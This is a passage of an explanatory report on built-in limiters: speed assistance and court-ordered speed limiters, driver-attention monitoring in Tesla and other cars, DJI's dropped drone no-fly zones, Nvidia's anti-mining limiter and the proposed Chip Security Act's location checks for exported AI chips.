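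New York City has tried a stronger version in its own vehicles. A federal research centre's evaluation found in 2024 that vehicles with the device spent 64% less of their time at more than 11 mph over the limit. The city then expanded the scheme to 500 vehicles, including 158 that regularly sped, according to Government Fleet's *DCAS and US DOT Volpe Issue Report on Intelligent Speed Assistance*. These results are encouraging, but the drivers were city employees, and a private owner can't be disciplined for pressing the off button.

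Neither result is much evidence about the cheapest version, which beeps. While the EU rules were in draft, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, pointed out that a survey by the carmakers' association had found drivers 90% likely to switch off a system with acoustic warnings. ETSC wanted the EU to allow only speed control and a stiffer pedal, but the EU also allowed the beep. After the rules came out, ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* still described the systems that cut engine power as the most effective and most popular with drivers.

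The 90% figure is based on people's predictions of their own behavior, which are often poor. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, measured the use of some older warning systems more reliably by checking the settings of 983 cars brought to dealerships for servicing. Owners had left front-crash prevention on in 93% of the cars that had it, but lane-keeping systems in only 51%. Lane systems warn often and frequently misjudge what the driver intends, which is also the usual complaint about speed warnings. But many of those lane systems stayed off once someone had switched them off, whereas speed assistance turns back on each time the car starts.

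Better data should exist, because the European Commission required carmakers to report the share of driving time or distance with the system on and how often drivers override it, separately for each type of feedback. The first results were due in July 2024, with more at least every six months for two years. These data could show whether choosing a beep over pedal feedback was a mistake.

### Limiters that a court orders

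American programmes are aimed at drivers who have already shown that warnings don't stop them speeding. WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* describes its reporter's ride in a demonstration car on the eve of the Virginia programme's launch. When the driver held the accelerator to the floor, an alarm sounded and the car stayed at 25 mph on one street and 45 mph on another. Like the European devices, this one uses satellite positioning to find the speed limit, but the driver can't override it by pressing harder.

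#### Virginia

Virginia's programme began on 1 July 2026. Judges may order a speed limiter for people convicted of reckless driving, which in Virginia includes driving 20 mph over the limit or faster than 85 mph on any road (Boleman, 2026, *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers*). Boleman describes the order as compulsory for anyone caught driving above 100 mph, but the bill, *Intelligent Speed Assistance Program established; penalty* (Virginia General Assembly, 2025), lets the judge suspend the driver's licence instead. The order usually lasts 60 days to six months, or six months to two years for street racing.

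Drivers who collect too many penalty points can choose between losing their licence for at least 90 days and driving with the limiter for nine months. If they don't reply to the letter within 30 days, they lose their licence.

The Code of Virginia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program; penalty* requires the company that makes or distributes the device to install and maintain it. The driver pays unless a court or the programme finds that they can't afford to. The Commission on the Virginia Alcohol Safety Action Program, which already supervises breath-test locks for drunk drivers, certifies each type of device and checks that drivers comply. The device must record every attempt to tamper with it. The company must be able to send the log to the commission within 24 hours of collecting it, but the statute doesn't specify how often the company must collect it. In July 2026,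 nearly four weeks after the launch, the commission's *Notice of Intended Regulatory Action* (2026) announced that the commission intended to consider a detailed regulation for the programme.

Anyone who tampers with the limiter commits a crime, including a friend or mechanic who does it for the driver. The maximum penalty is 12 months in jail and a $2,500 fine (Augenstein, 2025, *Virginia will be 1st state to order reckless drivers to install speed-limiting*).

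WTKR's *Virginia reckless driving program installs 90 devices in first 3 months* reports that after three months the programme had received 145 referrals and 90 cars had a working device. Some of the other 55 drivers may have been waiting for an appointment. It is too early for evidence on crashes.

#### Washington

Washington's law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2029. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1596* (2025), the state licensing department approves the companies that install and monitor the devices, and their staff must pass a criminal background check every year. Virginia certifies the device itself, but Washington accepts the company's declaration that its device meets the rules.

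The device must let the driver exceed the limit up to three times a month. This seems a sensible allowance for emergencies, although the text doesn't limit it to them. The driver remains fully responsible for speeding, even if the device's map is wrong.

Washington also bars the company from sharing the data without a court order, except for data about installing and removing the device. This stops a private company from reporting all of a driver's movements to the state, but it could also make tampering harder to notice. Washington's licensing department may learn only that the device was installed and later removed, whereas Virginia gets a record of each tampering attempt.

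A driver who tampers with the device, or asks someone else to, commits a gross misdemeanour, and so does anyone who knowingly helps. SlashGear's *Another US State Wants To Put Speed Limiting Devices On The Cars* puts the maximum penalty at a year in jail and a $5,000 fine. Drivers returning from a suspension must keep the device for 120 days, or 150 in reckless-driving cases, according to Kent Reporter's *WA to rein in fast drivers with speed limiters*. Drivers must keep it for at least six months if a court sentencing them for a crime finds that they were speeding excessively.

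The driver can usually drive an employer's vehicle without a limiter during working hours. This exemption protects people's jobs, but it leaves a large gap, because a delivery driver who speeds may do most of his driving in that vehicle.

#### The District of Columbia

The District's programme has run since 1 October 2025, according to its motor-vehicle department (DC DMV, 2025). It is compulsory for residents convicted of aggravated reckless driving, for example by going 30 mph over the limit. DC DMV's *ISA Program Frequently Asked Questions* gives the term as one year for a first conviction, two for a second and three for a third. Drivers who don't enrol within 30 days lose their licence and vehicle registrations until they do, so they can't avoid the programme by waiting out a suspension.

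Only a company the department has authorised may install the device, and only its technicians may turn it off. An emergency override allows a limited amount of extra speed for a short time. The device restricts the accelerator and doesn't apply the brakes.

The department handles tampering itself. DC DMV's *ISA Program Penalties and Violations* says it can remove the driver from the programme, which means at least another year without a licence, or extend the driver's term by 60 days for a first violation, 90 for a second and 120 for each one after that. The part of the D.C. Code that created the programme, as FindLaw published it in 2024, sets no criminal penalty for tampering. A driver who disables the device could therefore go to jail for a year in Virginia but might only have to keep the device for two more months in D.C.

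#### What the orders can and can't do

None of these three programmes lets drivers speed whenever they choose, but Washington and the District both allow some overriding. Arizona's version, due in July 2027, must allow drivers to go 10 mph over the limit for 60 seconds, according to Land Line's *Speed limiters are moving beyond trucks. What happens next?*. Unlike in Europe, the law limits how much drivers can override the device, and someone else controls the off switch.

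Supporters compare the devices with breath-test locks. The comparison is fair in that both let people keep driving to work and both control only the car they are installed in. All three programmes forbid the driver from using an unequipped car, though Washington exempts work vehicles, but the device can't detect when its driver borrows another car. To catch this, police would have to stop that car and check the driver's licence.

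Suspending a licence has the same weakness to a greater degree. Washington's legislature cites an estimate that more than 70% of people with suspended licences keep driving. A suspension does not physically restrain these drivers, but a limiter in their usual car should restrain at least some of them.

More states are passing similar laws. Maryland's took effect on 1 October 2026, and Land Line lists later start dates for Hawaii and Illinois. New York City will require the devices for drivers who get 16 or more speed-camera tickets in a year. Land Line also reports a new law in Georgia, while Boleman says the governor vetoed a Georgia bill aimed at street racers. They may be describing different bills.

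### Checking that the driver is watching

In a partly automated car, the driver may stop paying attention. The car steers within its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but it can fail without warning, so the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Driver monitoring is a limiter meant to enforce this. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives increasingly insistent warnings and eventually slows down or withdraws the automated steering.

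Early systems checked whether the driver was holding the steering wheel. A sensor in the steering column measures torque, the small twisting force that a resting hand puts on the wheel. If it detects none for a while, the car alerts the driver to take hold. This method is cheap because the car already has the sensor for its power steering, but it can miss a relaxed hand that puts no force on the wheel, and it can't detect whether the driver is reading a text message. Some cars use a touch-sensitive wheel instead, which can detect a relaxed hand but still can't detect whether the driver is distracted.

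Newer systems point a camera at the driver's face. Software estimates which way the head is turned and often where the eyes are looking, and infrared light lets the camera work at night. This comes much closer to measuring attention, though a driver can stare straight ahead while thinking about something else. Sunglasses and poor light can also defeat the eye tracking, in which case the system must rely on head position or the steering wheel.

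The EU now requires a distraction warning in all new cars, automated or not. It must alert drivers who look away from the road for about three and a half seconds at speeds above 50 km/h, or six seconds at lower speeds. The warning doesn't slow the car.

The United States has no comparable federal standard, and the IIHS has tried to fill the gap with ratings. To get the top rating, "good", a system must check where the driver is looking and whether their hands are ready to steer. It must also give several kinds of alert in quick succession, slow the car if the driver doesn't respond, and then stay off for the rest of the trip. In its first round, in March 2024, the IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems "poor", including both of Tesla's, and two "marginal". The system in the Lexus LS was rated "acceptable", and none was rated "good". The ratings are based on the design of the safeguards, so a poor rating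 doesn't prove that a car crashes more often.

The IIHS has also studied what drivers do once they are familiar with the warnings. In a study published in September 2024, it and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded 14 people who had never used Tesla's Autopilot as they drove a 2020 Model 3 for about a month. They covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. In about half of these cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds, mostly by nudging the wheel.

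After the first week, drivers reacted sooner to warnings, so far fewer warnings escalated to the more urgent stages. But drivers also spent more time looking away and doing other things as the weeks went by. They had most likely learned how long they could ignore the road before the car warned them, and how little they had to do to stop the warning. In a companion study, 29 people who used Volvo's Pilot Assist for four weeks were more likely to do other things while the system was on than while driving unaided.

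These samples are small, and nobody knows how the same 14 people would have behaved with a stricter system. The IIHS correctly concluded that escalating warnings change behaviour, but drivers adapt to whatever the car measures, for example by applying force to the steering wheel if the car measures that.

### Tesla's attention warnings

Some Tesla owners did not want to respond to the car's steering-wheel warnings. In 2018 an American company was selling Autopilot Buddy, a defeat device that silenced these warnings, and advertising it as a way to reduce "nag". That June, NHTSA sent the company a letter telling it to stop selling the product.

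The federal ban on disabling safety equipment was an awkward basis for this, because no federal standard requires driver monitoring. But NHTSA also has wider powers over vehicle equipment that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. The agency made that kind of argument in its public announcement, saying that the product disabled an important safeguard and could endanger its buyers and other road users.

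Stopping the product did not affect drivers who ignored the warnings or satisfied them without paying attention. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after a series of Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. By the time it finished in April 2024, it had examined 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. NHTSA had enough data on 109 of these to work out when the hazard came into view, and in 59 of those it was visible for at least five seconds before the impact. The agency linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse of the system.

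It concluded that Tesla's driver monitoring was too weak for how much the system could do. That finding doesn't show how many crashes better monitoring would have prevented, because drivers of ordinary cars also hit visible hazards.

In December 2023, Tesla agreed to recall just over two million cars, nearly every Tesla on American roads, though it disputed NHTSA's analysis. A remote software update made the warnings more prominent and checked drivers more often on roads that Autopilot wasn't designed for. It also suspended drivers from using the automated steering if they repeatedly ignored the warnings.

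In April 2024, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened another into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the new software had been in at least 20 further crashes, and the agency's own early tests had raised doubts. The agency also noted that one part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and that the driver could easily reverse it. An optional setting is an odd remedy for drivers who don't pay enough attention, though it may be reasonable for other safety features. The inquiry was still open in late 2025.

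Meanwhile, Tesla had been relaxing its checks elsewhere. In July 2023 NHTSA had demanded information about a hidden setting, nicknamed "Elon mode" by hackers, that let a driver go for long periods without a prompt to touch the wheel. In 2024 Tesla began dropping that prompt for drivers using its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), as long as the cabin camera showed them watching the road. This is defensible, since tracking a driver's eyes is a better check than detecting a hand on the wheel.

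Tesla's next step is harder to defend. In December 2025 Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, was asked on X whether the latest version of its software allowed drivers to text. He said it did, "depending on context of surrounding traffic". Nearly every American state bans texting while driving, and the software still required a driver who could take over at any moment. Tesla itself had decided to be less strict, without anyone tampering with the cars.

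In January 2026 Tesla stopped including Autopilot's automated steering with new cars in the United States and Canada, so buyers now need Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to get it. The recall had dealt with Autopilot, so the safeguard that matters for these buyers is how strictly Tesla monitors drivers using Full Self-Driving. Without a federal standard, Tesla largely decides this itself, though NHTSA can demand another recall.

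### Dividing the blame: the Benavides case

In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at the end of the road at about 60 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Chevrolet, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

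Both victims were bystanders who had not agreed to the risks of automated steering. McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who then took Tesla to trial in federal court in Miami. They argued that Tesla had let Autopilot run on roads it wasn't designed for, done too little to keep drivers attentive, and encouraged people to trust the system too much.

Tesla blamed McGee alone because he was speeding, had taken his eyes off the road, and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the car's speed. Tesla also said that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. These are serious points, and McGee accepted responsibility. But Tesla provided the override he used, and it was predictable that a driver with automated steering might look for a dropped phone.

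On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

The percentages of fault matter more in Florida than in some other places because a Florida defendant generally pays only its own share of the victims' losses. If a driver who bears two-thirds of the fault has no money, the victims may not recover that part. The EU's new liability rules would instead make the maker of a defective car pay an injured bystander in full.

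The percentages of fault that one jury assigns don't bind the next jury, and a verdict about a 2019 car is weak evidence about the cameras in a 2026 one. Tesla immediately said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, which left Tesla to take its case to the federal appeals court in Atlanta.

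## No-fly zones built into DJI drones

Geofencing is a limiter that restricts a device based on its location. DJI, a Chinese company and the world's largest drone maker, began building it into its drones in 2013, when few countries had detailed rules for flying them. The no-fly zones were meant to keep customers from accidentally flying over places such as airports, prisons and government buildings. From January 2024, DJI replaced the zones, region by region, with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. No law required DJI to create or keep the zones.

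### How a drone refuses to fly

The drone works out its position from satellite signals, as a phone does, and its software compares that position with a stored map of zones. If the drone is inside a closed zone, the motors won't start. If it approaches one in the air, it stops at the boundary.

A drone can carry an airport's outline for years, but its map needs regular updates because aviation authorities also close airspace for a few hours or days, for instance around a wildfire. Leswing (2015) reported in *Why Your Drone Can’t Fly Near Airports Anymore* that DJI added temporary closures to its maps in November 2015. A pilot has to connect to the internet after a closure begins, or the drone's map won't include it.

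The zones also differed in strictness. A pilot with a verified account could unlock some zones without waiting for approval, which made those limiters overridable. The strictest zones were hard limiters, where the pilot had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to review the application and issue an unlocking licence.

DJI extended the zones after one of its drones crash-landed on the White House grounds in January 2015. Kedmey (2015) reported that an update would stop the company's drones from flying within 15.5 miles of downtown Washington and add zones around more than 10,000 airports. DJI called the update mandatory but didn't force most owners to install it.

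The security writer Bruce Schneier expected built-in no-fly zones to fail. In *Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones* (2015), he compared them to digital rights management, the locks that publishers put on films and music and that people keep breaking. The comparison is imperfect because people who copy a locked film know what they are doing, whereas someone flying a new drone near an airport may not know that the airspace is closed. A built-in no-fly zone will still stop that person, even if a determined pilot can bypass it.

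### From locks to warnings

The change began in January 2024 in Britain and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France. DJI announced that the change would reach the United States on 13 January 2025 and the remaining EU countries the same month (DJI, 2025). In November, the company began extending it to the rest of the world (DJI, 2025).

In the United States, DJI replaced its own map with data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace. The former no-fly zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app alerts the pilot, who can dismiss the alert and take off. DJI confirmed in writing that this applied everywhere in the country, including military sites and the White House, according to The Verge's *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports*. The British version had reportedly kept compulsory zones around airports.

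Pilots had to connect the app to the internet and tap "Update" to get the new map, so an owner who liked the old zones could presumably keep them for a while. But DJI said it would retire its unlocking service in early 2026. After that, an owner with the old map might have no way to get a licence to fly in a locked zone.

In the week of the American change, DJI told critics that the system had "always been an educational - not an enforcement - tool". That is hard to reconcile with motors that wouldn't start. The remaining warnings are educational, but they are weaker than the overridable speed control in some European cars, which at least slows the car.

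### DJI's reasons

DJI's first argument is that regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight. Adam Welsh, its head of global policy, told Hollister in *DJI explains why it won’t stop drones from flying* that a Cessna doesn't prevent its pilot from flying anywhere, and that the pilot has to know where it is legal to go.

This account of the law is accurate, but the comparison with a Cessna is weak because a Cessna pilot has had many hours of training. Welsh said that when DJI started, anyone could buy a drone in an electronics shop and have it in the air within 30 minutes. American rules now require some safety training for people who fly for fun, but far less than a Cessna pilot needs.

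DJI also argues that remote identification, or Remote ID, gives authorities a better tool. A drone with Remote ID broadcasts its identity, its location and its operator's location by radio. DJI compares this to a licence plate. The American requirement took full effect in early 2024, but drones under 250 grams, which include some of DJI's most popular models, are generally exempt if people fly them for fun. Remote ID makes careless pilots easier to find and may deter some of them. But it can't stop a drone that is already heading for a runway, and it does little to stop pilots who don't know they are breaking a rule.

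DJI's best argument is that the zones blocked lawful flights. A roof surveyor could get the FAA's permission almost instantly through an automated system called LAANC, then miss the approved time slot while waiting for DJI. Welsh estimated that about half of American urban areas lie in airspace where pilots need the FAA's permission. DJI's map also sometimes misinformed pilots because it followed an international standard for the airspace around airports, which didn't always match the FAA's boundaries.

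Delays mattered most to the emergency services. Wayne Baker, who works with them for DJI, gave the example of searching for a missing autistic child in bad weather. DJI had a programme for approved organisations, but he said crews still had trouble when they travelled to another area or changed logins. Neither man could name a case in which a delay had led to death, injury or serious damage. Baker said one could reasonably infer that delays had reduced some victims' chances, which is plausible.

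These problems justify a faster way of unlocking zones, but they don't obviously justify removing every lock. The obvious remedy would have been to let drones directly accept the permissions that LAANC already issues automatically, but neither man said whether DJI had considered this. Welsh said the company had considered keeping locks at the most sensitive sites, but decided against it because they would still take responsibility away from the operator. Few surveyors need to fly over sites like the White House at short notice, so DJI's only argument for removing those locks was that responsibility should rest with the operator.

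Money may have played a part too. DJI employees had to review every application, and Welsh said the burden had been "growing exponentially", though he denied that saving money was ever a focus. DJI also denied that the change was related to its political troubles in the United States, where it faced a possible ban on new products. The earlier changes in Europe support that denial.

### Objections from DJI's former policy chief

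Brendan Schulman, who used to hold Welsh's job, called the change "a remarkable shift in drone safety strategy". He expected it to matter most among pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. He also wrote that there had been "substantial evidence" over the years that geofencing contributed significantly to aviation safety, although the posts that The Verge quoted don't describe that evidence.

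Schulman's point about uninformed pilots largely answers Welsh's remark that geofencing "was never going to stop a bad actor", though Welsh is right about bad actors. One man was jailed for four months after flying a drone over Vandenberg, a military base in California, during a restricted launch. According to AFOSI's *Chinese national sentenced following drone flight during restricted launch*, investigators found that he had searched online for the rules on flying there and had exchanged messages about software hacks for drones' altitude limits. A map in an app would have told him little he didn't already know. But a beginner who wants a nice view of an airport isn't a bad actor, and Welsh accepted that the zones had been a way of keeping newcomers out of certain areas.

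Hollister also asked whether regulators had left geofencing voluntary because the largest maker already provided it. Welsh replied that it would make no sense to worry about DJI's drones but not French or American ones. That is a good argument for a rule covering every maker, but it doesn't show that regulators would still have left geofencing voluntary if DJI had never had the zones.

### The collision over Los Angeles

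On 9 January 2025, four days before the American change, a small DJI drone hit a Super Scooper, a water-dropping firefighting aircraft, over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. The aircraft was on loan from Quebec and had two crew aboard.

The drone's pilot, Peter Akemann, launched it from the roof of a parking structure in Santa Monica to look at the damage. He flew it about a mile and a half towards the fire and lost sight of it, Courthouse News reports. The drone made a hole of roughly three by six inches in the firefighting plane's left wing. The plane was out of service for about five days, according to Firehouse's *Pilot of Drone that Hit 'Super Scooper' over Palisades, CA, Wildfire*. The collision also briefly halted all aerial firefighting at the Palisades Fire (Flying, *Pilot of Drone That Grounded Blaze-Battling ‘Super Scooper’ Pleads Guilty*), so it also endangered residents who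 were nowhere near the drone.

Akemann pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour count of unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft. In September 2025 a judge sentenced him to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention, and ordered him to pay about $156,000 in restitution and fines, according to KESQ's *Man who crashed drone into Super Scooper during Palisades Fire* (2025).

DJI announced the end of its no-fly zones within days of the crash, but the old system was still running when Akemann took off, so the change can't have caused the collision.

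The old system did cover the fire, though weakly. The FAA had temporarily closed the airspace, and Welsh said DJI had put a self-unlocking zone over it. Welsh didn't say whether Akemann's drone had received the zone, but if it had, Akemann could have overridden it. DJI chose this kind of zone because fire crews needed to fly their own drones there. Welsh argued that a hard lock might have stopped the firefighters but not the sightseers, since it would have reached only drones whose pilots had connected to the internet. It might have stopped Akemann, but only if he had connected in time.

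The case also shows the limits of Remote ID. The drone weighed less than 250 grams, so it may not have needed to broadcast anything, and DJI said it didn't know whether the drone had done so. The FBI had expected to identify the pilot by ordinary investigation. DJI gave an agent the buyer's email address and shipping details.

### What the law required

An FAA spokesman told The Verge that the agency "does not require geofencing from drone manufacturers". American law restricts where pilots may fly, with penalties for violations. DJI was therefore free to remove its zones, and the airports and fire services that had benefited from them had no right to make DJI keep them.

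The EU requires slightly more of makers. Under its 2019 product rules, many consumer drones must have "geo-awareness". The drone must be able to load current data on restricted zones and warn the pilot if it is about to breach one, but it doesn't have to stop. DJI's new system fits this approach, and the company began its European rollout in countries that had published their zones in the right technical format. If DJI dropped the warnings as well, new drones covered by the rules would no longer comply.

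### Evidence since the change

DJI says the European changes of 2024 produced "no evidence of increased risk". It published no figures with that claim and didn't explain how it had looked for the evidence. When The Verge asked whether it had done a risk analysis before the American change, DJI talked about Remote ID and repeated the claim about Europe but didn't mention a study. If the British airport zones did stay in place, the European experience is also weaker evidence about the effects of removing every lock, as DJI did in the United States.

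Counts of drone sightings wouldn't show what effect DJI's update had, because a witness who sees a drone near a runway can rarely tell who made it, let alone whether its software would once have stopped it. In 2025, unexplained drone flights shut airports in Europe and passed near military and nuclear sites. Officials suspected Russia but had no firm confirmation, so blaming DJI's update for those flights would be a guess.

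Arrests have the same problem. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) describes a 26-year-old Texan who faces charges after trying to film a church in Houston. He sounds like the kind of pilot a lock might have stopped, but one case can't show whether such flights have become more common. The most useful figure would be how often pilots fly on after seeing a warning, but DJI's announcements don't include it.

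### Moves to make geofencing compulsory

The EU has started to reconsider. In its *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security*, published in February 2026, the European Commission promised to "assess the technical conditions" for geofencing that would keep compliant drones from entering sensitive areas unintentionally. Officials eventually want software that blocks drones from flying there, according to The Straits Times' *EU eyes tighter registration, no-fly zones to tackle drone threats*. They admitted that tighter controls wouldn't stop people intent on causing trouble.

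An assessment is still far from a legal duty, and the Commission's firmer plans concern identification. Unmanned Airspace reports that the Commission wants to extend registration and Remote ID to drones above 100 grams and to prevent a drone from taking off until someone has entered an operator number. That would be a compulsory limiter, but one based on who is flying rather than where. The Commission may also extend geo-awareness to drones above 100 grams. *Réglementation européenne* (Fred, 2026), a French drone news article, reports that proposals for new requirements above that weight followed in September 2026.

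If the EU makes geofencing compulsory, somebody will have to unlock the zones for people with permission to fly. Welsh suspects that regulators avoided a mandate partly because of this work. An automated permit that the drone could read would remove much of the work. But every country would first need an accurate digital map of its zones, and the Commission is still pressing governments to improve their maps.

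The United States is concentrating on measures outside the drone. In 2026 the FAA proposed letting critical sites obtain flight restrictions over their own property, usually up to 400 feet. sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026) describes such a restriction as a "virtual no trespassing sign", which won't stop a pilot who doesn't know about it. A federal rule that took effect on 1 July 2026 sets out how trained state and local police may detect, track, disable or seize threatening drones, according to Mondaq's *Latest FCC, DOJ, DHS Actions On Drones Indicate An Increased Focus* (2026). That could protect a stadium with a trained team on site, but most places that DJI's map once covered won't have one.

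## The mining limiter in Nvidia graphics cards

Nvidia designs its GeForce graphics cards for video games, but the chips suit any job made up of many simple calculations. People also use them to run AI models at home, and in 2021 many used them to mine cryptocurrency. That February, Nvidia announced a card with a limiter that roughly halved its mining speed. Although nobody's safety depended on the limiter, the case is useful because Nvidia built the limiter partly into the chip, as some proposals for controlling AI chips would, and the public then had a financial reason to break it.

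### How the card recognised mining

The limiter targeted Ethereum, then the most popular cryptocurrency to mine on graphics cards. Miners' computers competed by repeating a calculation called a hash until one of them found a result that met a set requirement and earned its owner new currency. What a miner earned from a card therefore rose roughly in line with its hash rate, the number of hashes it computed per second. Miners were buying cards in bulk, and gamers struggled to find one at a normal price.

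The new RTX 3060 came with a driver (the software through which a computer uses the card) that looked for signs of Ethereum's algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50%, according to *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021). Notebookcheck put the speed at 25 million hashes a second with the limit and 45 to 50 million without it. The limiter had to detect mining from the pattern of the calculations, because games, AI and mining all run on the same circuits.

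If the limiter had been in the driver alone, an owner could have removed it by changing the driver. Bryan Del Rizzo, Nvidia's head of public relations for GeForce, said the limiter was "not just a driver thing". The driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked one another in a "secure handshake" that, he said, "prevents removal of the hash rate limiter" (TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*). As with signed firmware, the card should reject a driver or firmware that doesn't come from Nvidia.

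### How long it lasted

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021. In mid-March, Nvidia released a driver for software developers that left out part of the limiter's code, and two German hardware sites confirmed that the card could mine at full speed with it. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the limit in some configurations. The handshake didn't prevent this because the driver came from Nvidia.

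Nvidia withdrew the driver, but Notebookcheck found that people could still download it elsewhere. A later driver restored the limiter, and Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti* reports that products shipped after mid-May would require that driver. Nvidia also added the limiter to newly made cards of three more powerful models, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate" so buyers could tell them apart. It didn't limit cards of those models that people already owned. Someone with an early RTX 3060 and a copy of the March driver could avoid the restored limiter by not updating.

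In August 2021 the developers of a mining program got the newer cards to about 70% of full speed, which meant about 40% more income than at half speed. In February 2022 hackers who had stolen internal data from Nvidia demanded that it remove the limiter. In May 2022 NiceHash, a company that runs a marketplace for mining power, announced that its software could mine Ethereum at full speed on most of the limited cards.

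Four months later, on 15 September 2022, Ethereum replaced mining with a method in which participants put up currency as a deposit. Nobody needed a fast graphics card to take part anymore, so the demand ended.

How long the limiter lasted depends on which failure counts. Nvidia released the faulty driver less than three weeks after the first card's launch, and outsiders recovered full speed on most cards a little over 14 months after that launch. The newer cards, on sale from about late May 2021, kept the full limit for around three months and some limit for almost a year, which was nearly three-quarters of the time in which anyone could have mined Ethereum on them.

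### A narrow lesson

AnandTech concluded that this kind of software protection is only as strong as its weakest link. In March 2021 that link was Nvidia's own release process. A company that can turn off a limiter for testing has to keep that ability from the public for as long as the limiter matters, and one careless upload can release it.

Money was a bigger factor in the later defeats of the limiter. Miners with hundreds of cards had much more to gain from bypassing it than most owners who dislike a limiter, and once one programmer had done so, other miners only had to download the program.

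A limiter in a chip can be useful even if it only works for a while. Miners buy cards as an investment, so a year at reduced speed costs them income even if full speed comes later, and this makes them less willing to outbid gamers in the meantime. It is hard to know whether gamers got more cards, because a worldwide chip shortage and swings in cryptocurrency prices were also affecting supply and demand. But Nvidia only needed to hold miners off until the boom ended, and it came fairly close. A scooter's speed cap is needed for longer, because a speeding scooter will be just as dangerous to pedestrians in ten years.

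The limiter also protected a sales policy. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports that Nvidia launched a separate line of mining processors, without graphics output, alongside the RTX 3060. Keeping miners away from gaming cards helped gamers, but it also helped Nvidia sell the mining processors. When the limiter failed, some gamers may have paid more for a card, but nobody was hurt. If the limiter had prevented injuries, Nvidia might have spent more on it, and fewer people might have felt entitled to remove it.

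### Making AI chips report where they are

The more recent argument about controls in Nvidia's products concerns smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but buyers elsewhere can acquire them legally and pass them on to China. In May 2025 eight members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act, which would have required makers to add location verification to the chips before exporting them (Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025)).

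One way to verify a chip's location is to time a signal. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so if the answer arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip must be no more than about 1,000 km away. Delaying the answer can only make the chip seem farther away. The chip also has to sign its answer with a secret key, because otherwise another machine could reply in its place.

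Real connections are slower and less direct than a straight fibre, which limits the precision of the location estimate. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the precision is about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not two neighbouring warehouses.

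Location verification only gives the authorities information, like a drone's Remote ID. It doesn't stop a chip from doing anything, so by itself it isn't a limiter. Before the bill was introduced, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who co-leads it, also planned to have regulators write rules to prevent chips from starting up without the proper export licence. Blocking startup would have been a severe form of hard limiter.

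### What the Chip Security Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In early December congressional leaders agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave his approval on 3 December. At that point the Act was likely to become law.

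The most detailed recent version is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which the bill's lead sponsor offered in June. The final wording may differ, although Eastland's sources describe the later changes as minimal. The June text would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. Options include timed signals, periodic inspections of the customer's site, and attestations by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. The department could therefore implement the Act without requiring anything new in the chips themselves.

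The text doesn't cover consumer graphics cards, even those used to run AI models at home. It applies only to products "designed or marketed" for data centres, and it doesn't apply to chips inside the United States.

Under a clause about limiters, nothing in the text directs the department to require either a mechanism that hinders what a chip can do, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an earlier draft as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. The June clause is weaker because it doesn't forbid the department from using other powers to require kill switches.

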